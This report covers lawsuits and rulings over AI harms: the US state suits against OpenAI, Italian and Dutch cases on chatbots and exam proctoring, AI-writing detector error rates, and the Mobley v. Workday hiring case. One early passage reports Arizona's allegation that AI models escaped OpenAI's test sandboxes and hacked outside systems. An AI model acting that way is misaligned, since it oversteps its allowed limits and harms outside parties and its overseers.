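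Arizona also considers it unfair to offer medical, legal and accounting advice that is "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate". *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026), from the trade publication PYMNTS, reports that states have mostly pursued products that companies present as substitutes for licensed professionals. ChatGPT is a general chatbot, so the case against it is weaker than one against an app that its maker presents as a doctor. Arizona must show that people suffered because they followed bad advice, and that this harm outweighs the value other users get from quick, cheap answers. That value may be considerable for someone who cannot afford a lawyer.

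The last count has little to do with vulnerable users. Arizona alleges that OpenAI failed to secure the sandboxes (closed environments) where it tests models, that its AI then hacked outside systems, and that the company hid this from consumers. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) puts this allegation in its headline. Even if the incidents happened as the state describes, Arizona must still prove that OpenAI's silence deceived people who were deciding whether to use ChatGPT, and some of them, such as a parent choosing a homework helper, may never have thought about where OpenAI tests its models.

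The eight U.S. states suing OpenAI want court orders that would make it change ChatGPT and protect users better, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also want civil penalties, damages and the deletion of data. Some ask the courts to restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. A judge who orders better age checks can have an expert test them, but it is much less clear what evidence would show that a model is aligned with human values. This demand may also distract from the ones that would help children sooner.

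### Claims in the other states

Arkansas adds claims of negligence, public nuisance and defective design. These resemble the claims families brought against Character.AI and would require closer proof that the product caused harm. The state also relies on its own privacy law for children and teenagers. It alleges that OpenAI collected their data for targeted advertising and collected data that did not fit the service they were using. These privacy claims may be easier to prove, because if the law bans the collection, Arkansas does not need to show that a conversation injured anyone.

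Montana uses its general privacy law, which has special protections for minors. A company may not use design features that significantly increase or prolong a minor's use without consent from the minor, or from a parent if the user is a child. Montana alleges that OpenAI broke this rule and also took minors' data and precise locations without consent. Because the rule covers design directly, Montana has to show that the features kept minors on the app significantly longer and that nobody consented, while Arizona has to argue that humanlike flattery is deceptive or unfair. OpenAI could test whether the features prolong use by comparing versions of the chatbot, and the state can demand any such tests that OpenAI has already run.

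Iowa pays more attention to older people than the other states do. Its law allows higher penalties when a business deceives them, and the state argues that OpenAI sought them out, for example by holding events to teach older adults to use AI. Such events show that OpenAI knew older people used its product and wanted more of them to use it, but the teaching may also have made them less likely to trust the chatbot blindly. Much depends on what the organisers told them about its mistakes. The higher penalty would punish the company but would not by itself compensate a pensioner who had followed dangerous medical advice.

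### Florida and the Federal Trade Commission

Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's Office called it the first lawsuit of its kind by a state. Like Arkansas, Florida combines consumer law claims with product liability and negligence claims. It wants civil penalties and an order barring OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

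Florida's lawsuit relies partly on chat logs linked to an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, and the state is conducting a separate criminal investigation into OpenAI over the attack. The complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind" and a footnote reading "Not so", according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. OpenAI's statement is vague, so it is hard to prove false.

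The Federal Trade Commission acted on the same day as the eight states, sending OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each, according to an Axios report that Zweifel-Keegan cites. The demands, which work much like subpoenas, seek documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. They go further than the Commission's 2025 questions about companion chatbots because the Commission uses such demands to investigate whether a particular company has broken the law. The demands are not accusations, and the Commission may close an investigation without bringing a case.

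### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and reminders to take a break, but concedes that no system is perfect. In August 2026, two months before the eight suits, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In its answer to Florida, the company also described a tool that estimates a user's age and applies the more protective version when the estimate is uncertain. This is a better approach than Replika's because a child could not necessarily get past it just by entering a false date of birth.

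Florida calls the safeguards inadequate. Someone could test how well they work, as the Garante tested Replika's, but no court has yet heard evidence on it. The new features may protect OpenAI against an order to add them. They help less in defending its conduct in earlier years, because a state can argue that the company could have offered the same protection sooner.

OpenAI also wants policies that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". It has a point, because a court order would bind only OpenAI, and a teenager could move to a competitor with weaker controls. But the states' consumer laws already apply to its competitors, and a ruling against OpenAI would serve as a warning to them. Federal efforts to override state AI laws may also leave these consumer laws in place, because they are not specific to AI.

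### How the two routes compare

Italy acted much faster at first. The Garante stopped both chatbots within days or weeks of learning of a problem and required changes before they could return. No state sued OpenAI until three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. The Garante could act quickly because it had emergency powers, but its final decisions took far longer. Ireland offers more evidence that early pressure works. After the Irish authority applied for an urgent court order in August 2024, the social network X agreed, without a fine, to stop using EU users' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, such interventions are valuable but set no legal precedent.

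The American cases could involve far more money. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that Meta had just agreed to pay 18 billion dollars in a settlement over children's safety, more than a thousand times the annulled Italian fine. The settlement is an uncertain guide to the OpenAI cases, since 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. The amount also depends on how courts count violations. Arizona can ask for up to 10,000 dollars for each wilful violation, so the maximum would be a billion dollars if a court counted 100,000 affected accounts separately, but only 10,000 dollars for a misleading advert counted once.

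The Garante also had an easier case to prove. It investigated, decided and imposed the fine itself, and the company had to show that it had complied. The states must persuade a judge or jury, but they can obtain internal documents and question employees under oath, which may reveal what OpenAI knew about dependence or self-harm. A settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence from the public.

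Neither route has yet paid a user anything. The Italian fines would go to the state. Italian users benefited mainly from a safer product, but adults who had come to rely on a Replika companion lost access to it. An Arizona court could order OpenAI to refund customers, but a teenager on the free version has paid nothing to refund. To get compensation, she or her parents would probably have to bring their own case and prove that ChatGPT harmed her. Dozens of private suits against OpenAI are under way.

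## Students watched and judged by software

A student can rarely refuse the software that her university uses to watch her exam or check who wrote her essay, because refusing may mean failing the course. She has less choice than someone who distrusts a companion chatbot and can delete it. If the software wrongly flags her, she may have to disprove an accusation of cheating.

### How remote exam monitoring works

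In some remote exams a person watches the student live, and in others staff look through recordings afterwards. When the monitoring is automated, software picks out suspicious moments for a person to review.

An automated exam starts with an identity check. The student shows her identity card to the webcam, and the software looks for a face in the picture. Some products also compare the face with the card. During the exam the software may follow her eyes and head, listen through the microphone, look for a second person and record which programs she opens. It flags anything unusual. Many products combine the flags into a suspicion score, which staff use to decide whose recording to watch first. Proctorio, an American company that sells such software, stresses that its system leaves all final decisions to exam staff.

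An honest student can run into trouble at each of these steps. If the camera does not detect her face, she may not get into the exam. *AI Cards* (2024) uses an invented monitoring tool to show how a company might document such risks. The risks listed include lower accuracy for darker skin and more false alarms for people with glasses. Yoder-Himes and colleagues found evidence of the first risk in a real program in 2022, which was significantly more likely to flag women with darker skin than men or lighter-skinned women, according to *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024).

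Disabled students have further problems. In *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams*, Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 students at American colleges who had official disability accommodations. One student, who leans towards the screen and clicks on a magnifier to read, reached the maximum number of flags, and the proctor ended her exam halfway through. When she explained the flags, the proctor replied that these were the procedures. She later retook the exam under a more lenient proctor. Another student, who has ADHD, said that anxiety about being on camera made their hand flapping and foot movements worse. Seven students said the monitoring harmed their concentration. The researchers also cite a press report about a student who looked after younger siblings at home during the pandemic and was flagged for their noise.

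Sixteen interviews cannot show how often this happens. But human review did not help the student with the magnifier, because the proctor counted the flags without considering what had caused them.

It is also unclear how much cheating the software catches. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* mentions a 2021 experiment in which a monitoring program flagged none of the six students researchers had asked to cheat. The software may still deter some students who believe it works.

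### Robin Pocornie's complaint

Robin Pocornie was studying for a master's degree in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam in 2020–21, when the pandemic moved most exams online. VU used Proctorio, which checked for a face in the webcam picture before showing the questions. Pocornie, who is Black, regularly got the messages "face not found" or "room too dark". The software also cut her off during exams, so she had to log in again. She ended up working with a lamp shining in her face.

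VU denied that her skin colour had anything to do with it, so she went to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on discrimination complaints. Its rulings are not binding, and it cannot impose fines or award damages (*Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*, Erasmus Magazine, 2022).

In a discrimination case of this kind, the complainant must first present facts that make discrimination plausible. The other side must then prove that it did not discriminate. Pocornie could not examine how Proctorio's software worked. In its interim ruling of December 2022, the Institute followed the EU's Court of Justice, which allows a person in that position to rely on more general evidence. According to the Institute's press release, republished as PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), two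 facts shifted the burden of proof to VU. Research showed that face detection generally works less well on darker skin, and both sides agreed that the software had caused her trouble on several occasions. No complaint about an algorithm had reached this stage before.

VU's first answer was weak. It had asked Proctorio, which denied any discrimination and cited an unpublished outside audit. VU also checked its own login records but gave no average login time for other students, so the Institute could not tell whether Pocornie's experience was unusual. The Institute gave VU ten weeks to provide a better answer.

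VU won the main part of the case because of the new data. On 17 October 2023 the Institute found that Pocornie had not experienced more problems than other students, and it attributed the problems she did have to other causes, such as a poor internet connection or her glasses, according to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023). Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws* cites figures from VU's investigation showing that she entered each of her 15 exams within a minute, apart from one delay of two minutes, which she attributed to her glasses in a chat with Proctorio's support staff.

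These figures do not fully answer her complaint. A student who has learned to switch on a lamp before logging in may get in as fast as everyone else, so a normal login time is poor evidence that the software treated her normally. Comparing one student with all the others also cannot show whether dark-skinned students as a group had more trouble. To find out, VU would have needed data on students' skin colour or ethnic origin, which was hard to collect lawfully before the 2026 amendment to the AI Act eased the rules for bias checks.

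The Institute limited its finding to Pocornie's case and said that Proctorio or similar software might discriminate in other situations. It did not blame VU for failing to test the software first. Ad Valvas' *'VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint'* reports that the Institute accepted VU's reliance on Proctorio's own information because of the pressure of the pandemic. A year earlier, the Dutch education minister, Dijkgraaf (2022), had told parliament that educational institutions were responsible for providing an environment free of discrimination. The ruling set a fairly low standard for meeting that responsibility, at least in an emergency.

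Pocornie did win on another point. The Institute held that VU's seven-month delay in dealing with her complaint amounted to racial discrimination. NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023) reports that the student ombudsman had not wanted to take up the complaint and should have told her where else to go. In VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), the university apologised, promised to review how it handles complaints and said it would reconsider remote exams.

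Pocornie received no money, and the ruling came more than two years after the exams. Such rulings are not binding, but a government letter published by the Dutch Senate, the Eerste Kamer (2025), cites researchers who found that more than three-quarters of the Institute's findings of discrimination lead to measures. In Pocornie's case, the measures could only help later students.

### The fine against Bocconi University

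Bocconi University in Milan used a rival program, Respondus, during the pandemic. The software recorded students on video and took snapshots of them at random intervals, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker. A student complained to the Garante, the Italian data protection authority that later blocked Replika and ChatGPT. The Garante fined Bocconi 200,000 euros in September 2021. EDRi's *No biometric surveillance for Italian students during exams* (2021) reports that Bocconi had told students too little about how their data was used and had processed their biometric data without a legal basis. The authority also cited the GDPR's articles on impact assessments and on sending data outside the EU.

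The Italian student had a much easier task than Pocornie, because the case did not require proof that the software treated some people worse than others. The GDPR required Bocconi to justify recording its students at all. But the decision was about how Bocconi handled data, so it is little help to a student who wants to know whether the software misjudged her.

Data protection law does not ban exam monitoring outright. In 2020 an Amsterdam court let the University of Amsterdam use it over the objections of two student councils and a student. *From data subjects to data suspects* (2023), a legal article on exam monitoring, concludes that the GDPR and equality law have largely helped against its most intrusive forms. It also points to a gap in protection for people who are not covered by any protected ground. A student whose only problem is a noisy shared flat may well fall into that gap.

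Bocconi University still uses part of the Respondus software, a browser that stops students from opening other programs. Its exam privacy notice (Bocconi University, 2025) describes classroom exams that students take in this browser on their own devices. An instructor is in the room and can see why a student is leaning towards the screen.

### The ban on inferring students' emotions

The AI Act generally treats software that monitors students during tests as high-risk, but the resulting duties do not start until December 2027. Article 5(1)(f) of the Act, which already applies, prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the Act's bans, those exceptions are narrow, so a university could not use them to justify monitoring its students' general stress levels.

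The Commission also limits the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice or typing rhythm. The ban therefore does not cover software that infers a student's mood from the wording of her essay.

In one example from the guidelines, a university may use exam software to track where a student's eyes go and see whether she is reading forbidden notes, because the software doesn't infer her feelings. The ban applies if the same software also detects anxiety. It also applies to systems that infer students' interest or attention from their faces.

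The EU AI Act's ban on inferring students' emotions is hard to apply in practice. A program that reports that a student looked away from the screen for 40 seconds is probably lawful, but one that turns the same measurement into an attention score may not be. A company could therefore avoid the ban by supplying only the measurement and letting the teacher interpret it. A score for how likely a student is to be cheating probably falls outside the ban, because the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers "emotions or intentions", but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The ban also does little for a student with a tic, since the software flags her movements and not her feelings.

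In France, the data protection authority, the CNIL, enforces this ban in education, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports of any authority using the ban against emotion recognition in a school or university. Before the ban, data protection authorities sometimes treated emotion recognition as lawful if an organisation fixed certain faults. Fixing those faults can no longer make it lawful in education or at work unless one of the two exceptions applies.

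### How often AI detectors are wrong

Teachers also use software to judge whether a student wrote her own essay. A plagiarism checker can show the source that a student copied. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) points out that an AI detector gives only a label and a probability, so nobody can check its answer against evidence. Many detectors look for predictable wording, because language models tend to choose likely words. The measure is called perplexity, and it is low when a model can easily predict each next word. Writing by people with a limited vocabulary in a second language can also be predictable.

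The best-known evidence of this problem is a 2023 study in which Liang and co-authors tested seven detectors on English-test essays by Chinese students. One detector labelled nearly 98 per cent of the essays as AI-written, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). People still quote that figure, but it is weak evidence about the detectors universities can buy now.

Error rates differ enormously between AI-writing detectors. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written between 2018 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed. One detector wrongly flagged every manuscript and another flagged almost none. After a professional editor improved the English in the same manuscripts, one detector's false alarms rose from 25 to 32 per cent, and another's fell from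 17 to 8 per cent. So a student who pays for help with her English cannot know whether it will make her look more or less suspicious. The study did not include Turnitin or GPTZero, two detectors common in education.

The best commercial detectors now rarely flag human writing as AI-generated when their makers' strictest label is used. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), researchers tested the commercial detector Pangram for false alarms on 5,000 scientific abstracts, and it flagged one. If it did equally well on student work, a university that checked 50,000 honest essays a year would wrongly flag about ten, compared with 500 at an error rate of 1 per cent. But this caution also lets AI text go undetected. Pangram labelled between 27 and 45 per cent of AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human, depending on the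 field.

How often AI detectors flag human writing depends heavily on their settings, and an accused student may not know which settings her teacher used. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false alarms when researchers tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT and counted only the label "AI". When they also counted "mixed" results and accepted lower confidence, GPTZero's false alarm rate for individual essays rose about tenfold.

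Light AI editing is probably a bigger risk now for people writing in a second language. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of abstracts with light AI edits, and GPTZero 38 to 49 per cent. AI did change these texts, so the flags are not exactly false, but a student who wrote her own essay and used AI to correct the grammar or translate a few sentences may have broken no rule. Someone who sets out to cheat has a better chance of avoiding a flag, because more than 96 per cent of AI-labelled rewrites escaped both detectors after further processing to make them sound human.

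There is little evidence on whether AI-text detectors wrongly flag neurodivergent students more often than others. Chambers and Kelley ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts from autism forums and general ones. It flagged 1.9 per cent of posts by likely autistic writers as AI-generated, and 1.5 per cent of the others. With all posts cut to 300 words, the figures were 1.7 and 1.2 per cent. The difference is statistically significant but small, and OpenAI released the detector in 2019 to recognise a much older model. Low perplexity, meaning predictable wording, does not explain the difference, because perplexity was slightly higher in the autistic writers' posts. The study gives a reason to test current detectors on essays by autistic students, which would be far more useful evidence than Reddit posts.

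Not all false accusations come from software, and nobody keeps an official count. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10 per cent of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Some of the accused may have used AI, but that would not easily explain the difference between the groups.

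### Orion Newby's case against Adelphi University

Orion Newby, who is autistic, started at Adelphi University in New York State in August 2024. He joined a programme that provides tutors for students with conditions such as autism and costs 5,000 dollars a semester. In November he handed in a history essay he had worked on with one of the tutors. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him for using AI. Turnitin had scored the essay as 100 per cent AI-generated, and Oelze thought it did not sound like Newby or any other college student, Newsday reports. Oelze also wrote that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, a writing program with AI features. Newby denied this.

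Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which both classified it as human-written. Adelphi's academic integrity officer nevertheless found him responsible and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. A second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later. He sued in July 2025.

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Judge Marber (2026) annulled the finding on 28 January 2026 and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. New York courts give private universities wide discretion over discipline, and intervene only if a university acted arbitrarily or did not substantially follow its own rules. Adelphi's rules promised students an adviser of their choice, but Newby had not had one. The officer had also ignored the results from the other two detectors. Marber further objected that an appeal to the person who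 made the original decision was not meaningful.

Her first ground was an email in which Oelze told Newby that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision. She concluded that the email undermined the accusation. That conclusion is debatable, because Oelze did not write that he had changed his mind, but the procedural faults would be serious even without the email.

Marber did not rule on disability discrimination or on Turnitin's accuracy, although Newby's lawsuit had argued that Turnitin was not accurate enough to support the finding. The decision is therefore most useful to students whose universities have also broken their own rules. Two of the tools that helped Newby were also AI detectors, and their results were no easier to verify than Turnitin's.

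It took 14 months from the accusation to clear his record. He had also asked for his tuition back, but the order awards him no money and does not mention the zero. His mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs.

### Why universities use these tools

Universities have good reasons to worry about cheating. Newsday cites a survey in which 73 per cent of college professors had dealt with academic integrity issues involving students' use of AI. Honest students lose out if others get top marks for work a chatbot did. Jim Samuel of Rutgers University doubts that anyone can usually prove AI use with enough certainty, but he told the newspaper that doing nothing would be "very counterproductive". Remote monitoring also let students take exams during the pandemic that they might otherwise have had to postpone. VU still considers remote exams important for students who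 cannot come to campus, including some disabled students.

There are reasons to check students' work, but they do not justify treating an AI detector's flag as proof. Turnitin itself describes its product as one tool among several. A growing number of colleges have banned AI detectors, and some professors have gone back to handwritten work in class. Handwritten work avoids false flags but can create difficulties for students who need a computer to write.

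### What a student can obtain

A student does best to request an accommodation before the exam. One student whom Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed told the disability office that they could not concentrate on camera, and was able to opt out of video monitoring. The Americans with Disabilities Act supports such requests because it requires accommodations that let a test measure a student's ability accurately. A request takes little effort, but it works only for students who can document a disability and are willing to disclose it.

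A student in the EU who is accused of cheating can use the GDPR to request her exam recording and the flags attached to it. She can also complain to the data protection authority, as the Bocconi student did. If a teacher has genuinely reviewed the flags, she cannot rely on the right to contest a decision made by software alone. If the accusation concerns an essay, her best evidence is usually her drafts and notes, which show how she wrote it, while a second detector's result only adds another probability.

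## Disabled job applicants and the Workday case

Job applicants screened out by software usually get a short rejection email that gives no reason, whereas a student accused of cheating at least learns of the accusation and can ask for the evidence. Few people have sued over hiring software. Experts cited in *Landmark Workday Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Discrimination Can Proceed, Judge Rules* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Allwork.Space, think this is partly because many applicants don't know when employers use it. The most important American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, began in February 2023. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

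### How screening software excludes disabled people

Employers use software to rank CVs, run tests and conduct video interviews. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bars them from using a test or criterion that screens out a disabled person who could do the job, unless it is job-related and the business needs it. Employers must also provide reasonable accommodations during hiring. Both duties apply even when another company made the software, according to the Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring*.

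Ranking software can exclude disabled applicants through proxies such as employment gaps. Suppose a program is trained on a firm's most successful current accountants, nearly all of whom have worked without a break. It may then give a low rank to an applicant who took 14 months off work for chemotherapy. The Justice Department also warns against comparing applicants with current staff because employers have long excluded disabled people from many jobs, so the staff may include few of them.

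Tests and interviews exclude people more directly. A timed test for a bookkeeping job can measure how fast an applicant reads with a magnifier rather than whether she can do the work. Software that analyses faces and voices may reject autistic applicants or people with speech impairments. Fixing a test for one group doesn't fix it for the others. The Justice Department gives the example of a transport agency whose test works for blind applicants but discriminates against people with autism or epilepsy.

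The best recent account of applicants' own experience is the American Foundation for the Blind's *Working with the Machine*, in which Shock and Silverman (2026) analysed a survey of 362 people who had looked for work in the previous two years, 251 of them disabled. Forty-two per cent of respondents had faced an automated interview or test, and disabled people faced them as often as others did.

One blind applicant had to take a speaking test that came with stern warnings against having other programs open. The applicant closed their screen reader, which reads the screen aloud, and paid a friend to click the buttons. Another applicant had to submit a video showing a 270-degree view of their face, and needed a caregiver's help because they could not hold a phone or turn their head to the right. A third used ChatGPT to describe the pictures in a reasoning test and kept getting different descriptions.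 An autistic applicant thought the questions "seemed designed to weed out anyone who isn't neurotypical".

The survey's figures are weaker evidence than these accounts. Ten per cent of disabled candidates ran out of time and 15 per cent had some other trouble, compared with 5 per cent of the other candidates in each case. But each 5 per cent was three people, so chance could easily explain the difference in how many ran out of time. Respondents were better educated than the general population, and many could not tell whether their test used AI. Shock and Silverman did not measure whether the tests kept anyone from getting a job.

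Most of these barriers have inexpensive solutions, such as another way to confirm identity or permission to keep a screen reader open. An applicant has to know what the test involves before she can ask for an accommodation, so the Justice Department suggests that employers describe the technology in advance and explain how to request one. Some people still won't ask. In an earlier survey by the same foundation, some respondents had waited to ask until they were hired because they feared a refusal or a bad reaction.

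### Derek Mobley's claim against a software vendor

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a finance degree, and he has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, a company whose software employers use to collect and sort applications, and never got one. He complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) in June 2021. According to Lexis Legal News, the agency dismissed his complaint in November 2022, which left him free to sue.

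Mobley sued Workday and none of the employers. This spared him from bringing a separate case against each company, in which a single rejection would have proved almost nothing. But the federal discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and do not mention software vendors. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his complaint because it did not contain enough facts to bring Workday under those laws, but she allowed him to amend it.

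The EEOC then supported him in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024), which opposed Workday's second attempt to have the case dismissed. Workday had compared itself to Microsoft, which does not become a tax adviser when someone works out their taxes in Excel. The agency replied that Excel does not decide anything about anyone's taxes, whereas Workday's system allegedly decides which candidates go forward. The EEOC wanted the court to treat Workday as an employment agency, an indirect employer or an employer's agent.

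In July 2024 Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be an employer's agent. The discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents. If an employer delegates a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting applicants at the first stage, whoever does that work can be liable for discrimination in it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) quoted Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". The law firm Seyfarth explains in its account of the ruling that a spreadsheet or an email program is different because nobody has delegated any responsibility to it.

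Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the claims of disparate impact, which need no proof of intent, go ahead. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists the facts that persuaded her, including the number of rejections and the emails that arrived outside business hours, within an hour of Mobley's application. The timing of those emails suggests that no person read his CV, but it doesn't show why the software rejected him, since a simple rule about a missing qualification could reject someone just as fast.

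Workday denies the allegations. In ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*, the company says that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". This could be a good defence, because employers can switch off or ignore the AI features, and a biased score harms nobody if the recruiter never looks at it. The court has not yet reached the factual question of whether recruiters follow the scores. The same question was central to the EU's SCHUFA case.

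The company also told HR Dive (2026) that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify" race, age or disability. This is a better defense against a claim of deliberate discrimination than against a claim of discrimination by proxy, which can happen without data on those traits.

### A collective action for older applicants

Mobley's biggest success so far concerns age. On 16 May 2025 Lin allowed him to notify other people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020, so that they could join his age claim. People must opt in to this kind of collective action, and the deadline was 7 March 2026, according to the radio station KCCR.

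The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that one Workday tool extracts the skills from a job advert and from an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Applicants differ in their qualifications, and employers differ in how much they rely on the result. But Lin reasoned that if the AI system disadvantages older people, it disadvantages all of them, and the same evidence would prove it. In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to people scored or ranked by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired later.

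Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. The decision is preliminary, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley only had to meet a "low bar". Workday can ask the judge to break up the collective once both sides have exchanged evidence.

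A disabled applicant gains little from this. She cannot join if she is 35, and at 50 she can join only with an age claim. The race and disability claims would need a class action, which has stricter requirements, and the plaintiffs were slow to prepare one. Two days before their request was due, Lin wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that the evidence strongly suggested their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". The lawyers had sent no subpoenas to Workday's customers, despite having had a customer list for three months. Lin cancelled the deadline so she could set a new one.

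### Jill Hughes's disability claim

Three more plaintiffs joined the case after November 2025. One of them, Jill Hughes, is a cancer survivor with asthma. She says employers rejected her hundreds of times, sometimes for lacking qualifications she had. On 6 March 2026 Lin dismissed her disability claim because the complaint did not explain how Workday's software could discriminate against someone with a physical disability.

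Three weeks later, Hughes's lawyers filed a new version alleging that the tools screen people out using proxies for disability: interruptions in employment, medical leave and "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery". On 22 June Lin allowed the claim to go ahead for Hughes and, according to HR Dive, for others in a similar position.

The ruling decided less about proxies than news reports suggested. Workday had argued only that Hughes was not allowed to add the new theory at this stage. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* points out that the company did not dispute that her allegations, if true, would amount to discrimination. Lin therefore did not need to examine the theory closely. Nobody has yet presented evidence that Workday's software marks down applicants for gaps.

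After the March ruling, the employment lawyer Bussing doubted in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a screening tool could tell from an application that someone has cancer or asthma. That is probably right for asthma, which often doesn't show in a CV. It is less convincing for cancer, because a tool could penalise the year away from work without recognising the illness. But parents, carers and people who were laid off also have gaps in their work history. Hughes will have to show that Workday's tools use such gaps and that doing so screens out people with her conditions.

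She will have to do it without Workday's test results. On 1 June a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. One argument for the ruling is that companies might test less if every bad result could end up in court. But the ruling also lets Workday tell the public that it tests its products rigorously to make sure they harm no protected group, while the people suing it cannot check that claim.

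The June ruling on California law may matter more for the money at stake. Workday had argued that the state's discrimination law could not cover a Texan who applied to a Texan employer. Lin disagreed, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters and that the rejections originate there. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she also held that Workday's liability would rest on its own conduct, whether or not the employer was liable too. California law has no equivalent of the federal cap, which limits some damages to 300,000 dollars per person even against the largest employers. But the plaintiffs' California claims concern age, race and sex, while Hughes's disability claim rests on the federal ADA.

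On 6 July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately against her ruling that the federal age law protects job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that it does not, so the age claim could still fail on appeal after years of work. The ADA expressly mentions job applicants, so the disability claim does not face the same dispute. No later ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026, and nobody has received anything from the case more than five years after Mobley complained to the EEOC.

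### Why the four-fifths rule works for sex and fails for disability

People usually prove disparate impact by comparing how often different groups are selected. In 1978, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of an adverse effect if it is below 80 per cent of the rate for the group selected most often. The guidelines that contain the rule cover race, sex and ethnic group, but expressly exclude age and disability.

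Here is an invented example. A company receives 1,000 applications, and its software sends 260 of them to a recruiter.

| Group | Applicants | Sent to recruiter | Selection rate | Compared with best-treated group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 180 | 30% | – |
| Women | 400 | 80 | 20% | 67% |
| Non-disabled applicants | 900 | 236 | 26.2% | – |
| Disabled applicants | 100 | 24 | 24% | 92% |
| Blind applicants only | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

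The rule works well for comparing women with men. Women's selection rate is 67 per cent of men's, which is well below the threshold, and with 400 women in the pool a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The software would have passed if it had selected 96 women. The result gives the company reason to find out what the software is doing, though it doesn't prove discrimination.

For disability, the same software passes easily at 92 per cent, even though it rejected all five blind applicants. Perhaps it includes a picture test that a screen reader cannot describe. The other 95 disabled applicants, who may have diabetes, epilepsy or a bad back, would have had no trouble with the pictures. Because their results are counted together with those of the blind applicants, the overall figure does not show that every blind applicant was rejected.

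Looking at blind applicants separately doesn't solve the problem, because five people are too few to draw a conclusion from. Even if software treated them exactly like non-disabled applicants, there would be a 22 per cent chance that it selected none of them. A company that checked 20 types of disability this way would get several alarming results from fair software.

In practice the company would not have these figures, because many applicants don't disclose a disability. Suppose only 20 of the 100 do, and the software selects five of them. Their selection rate is 25 per cent and the company passes. Selecting just one fewer would lower the rate to 20 per cent, and the company would fail. The five blind applicants may not be among the 20. A person who gave up because she couldn't complete the face video never becomes an applicant, so no calculation includes her.

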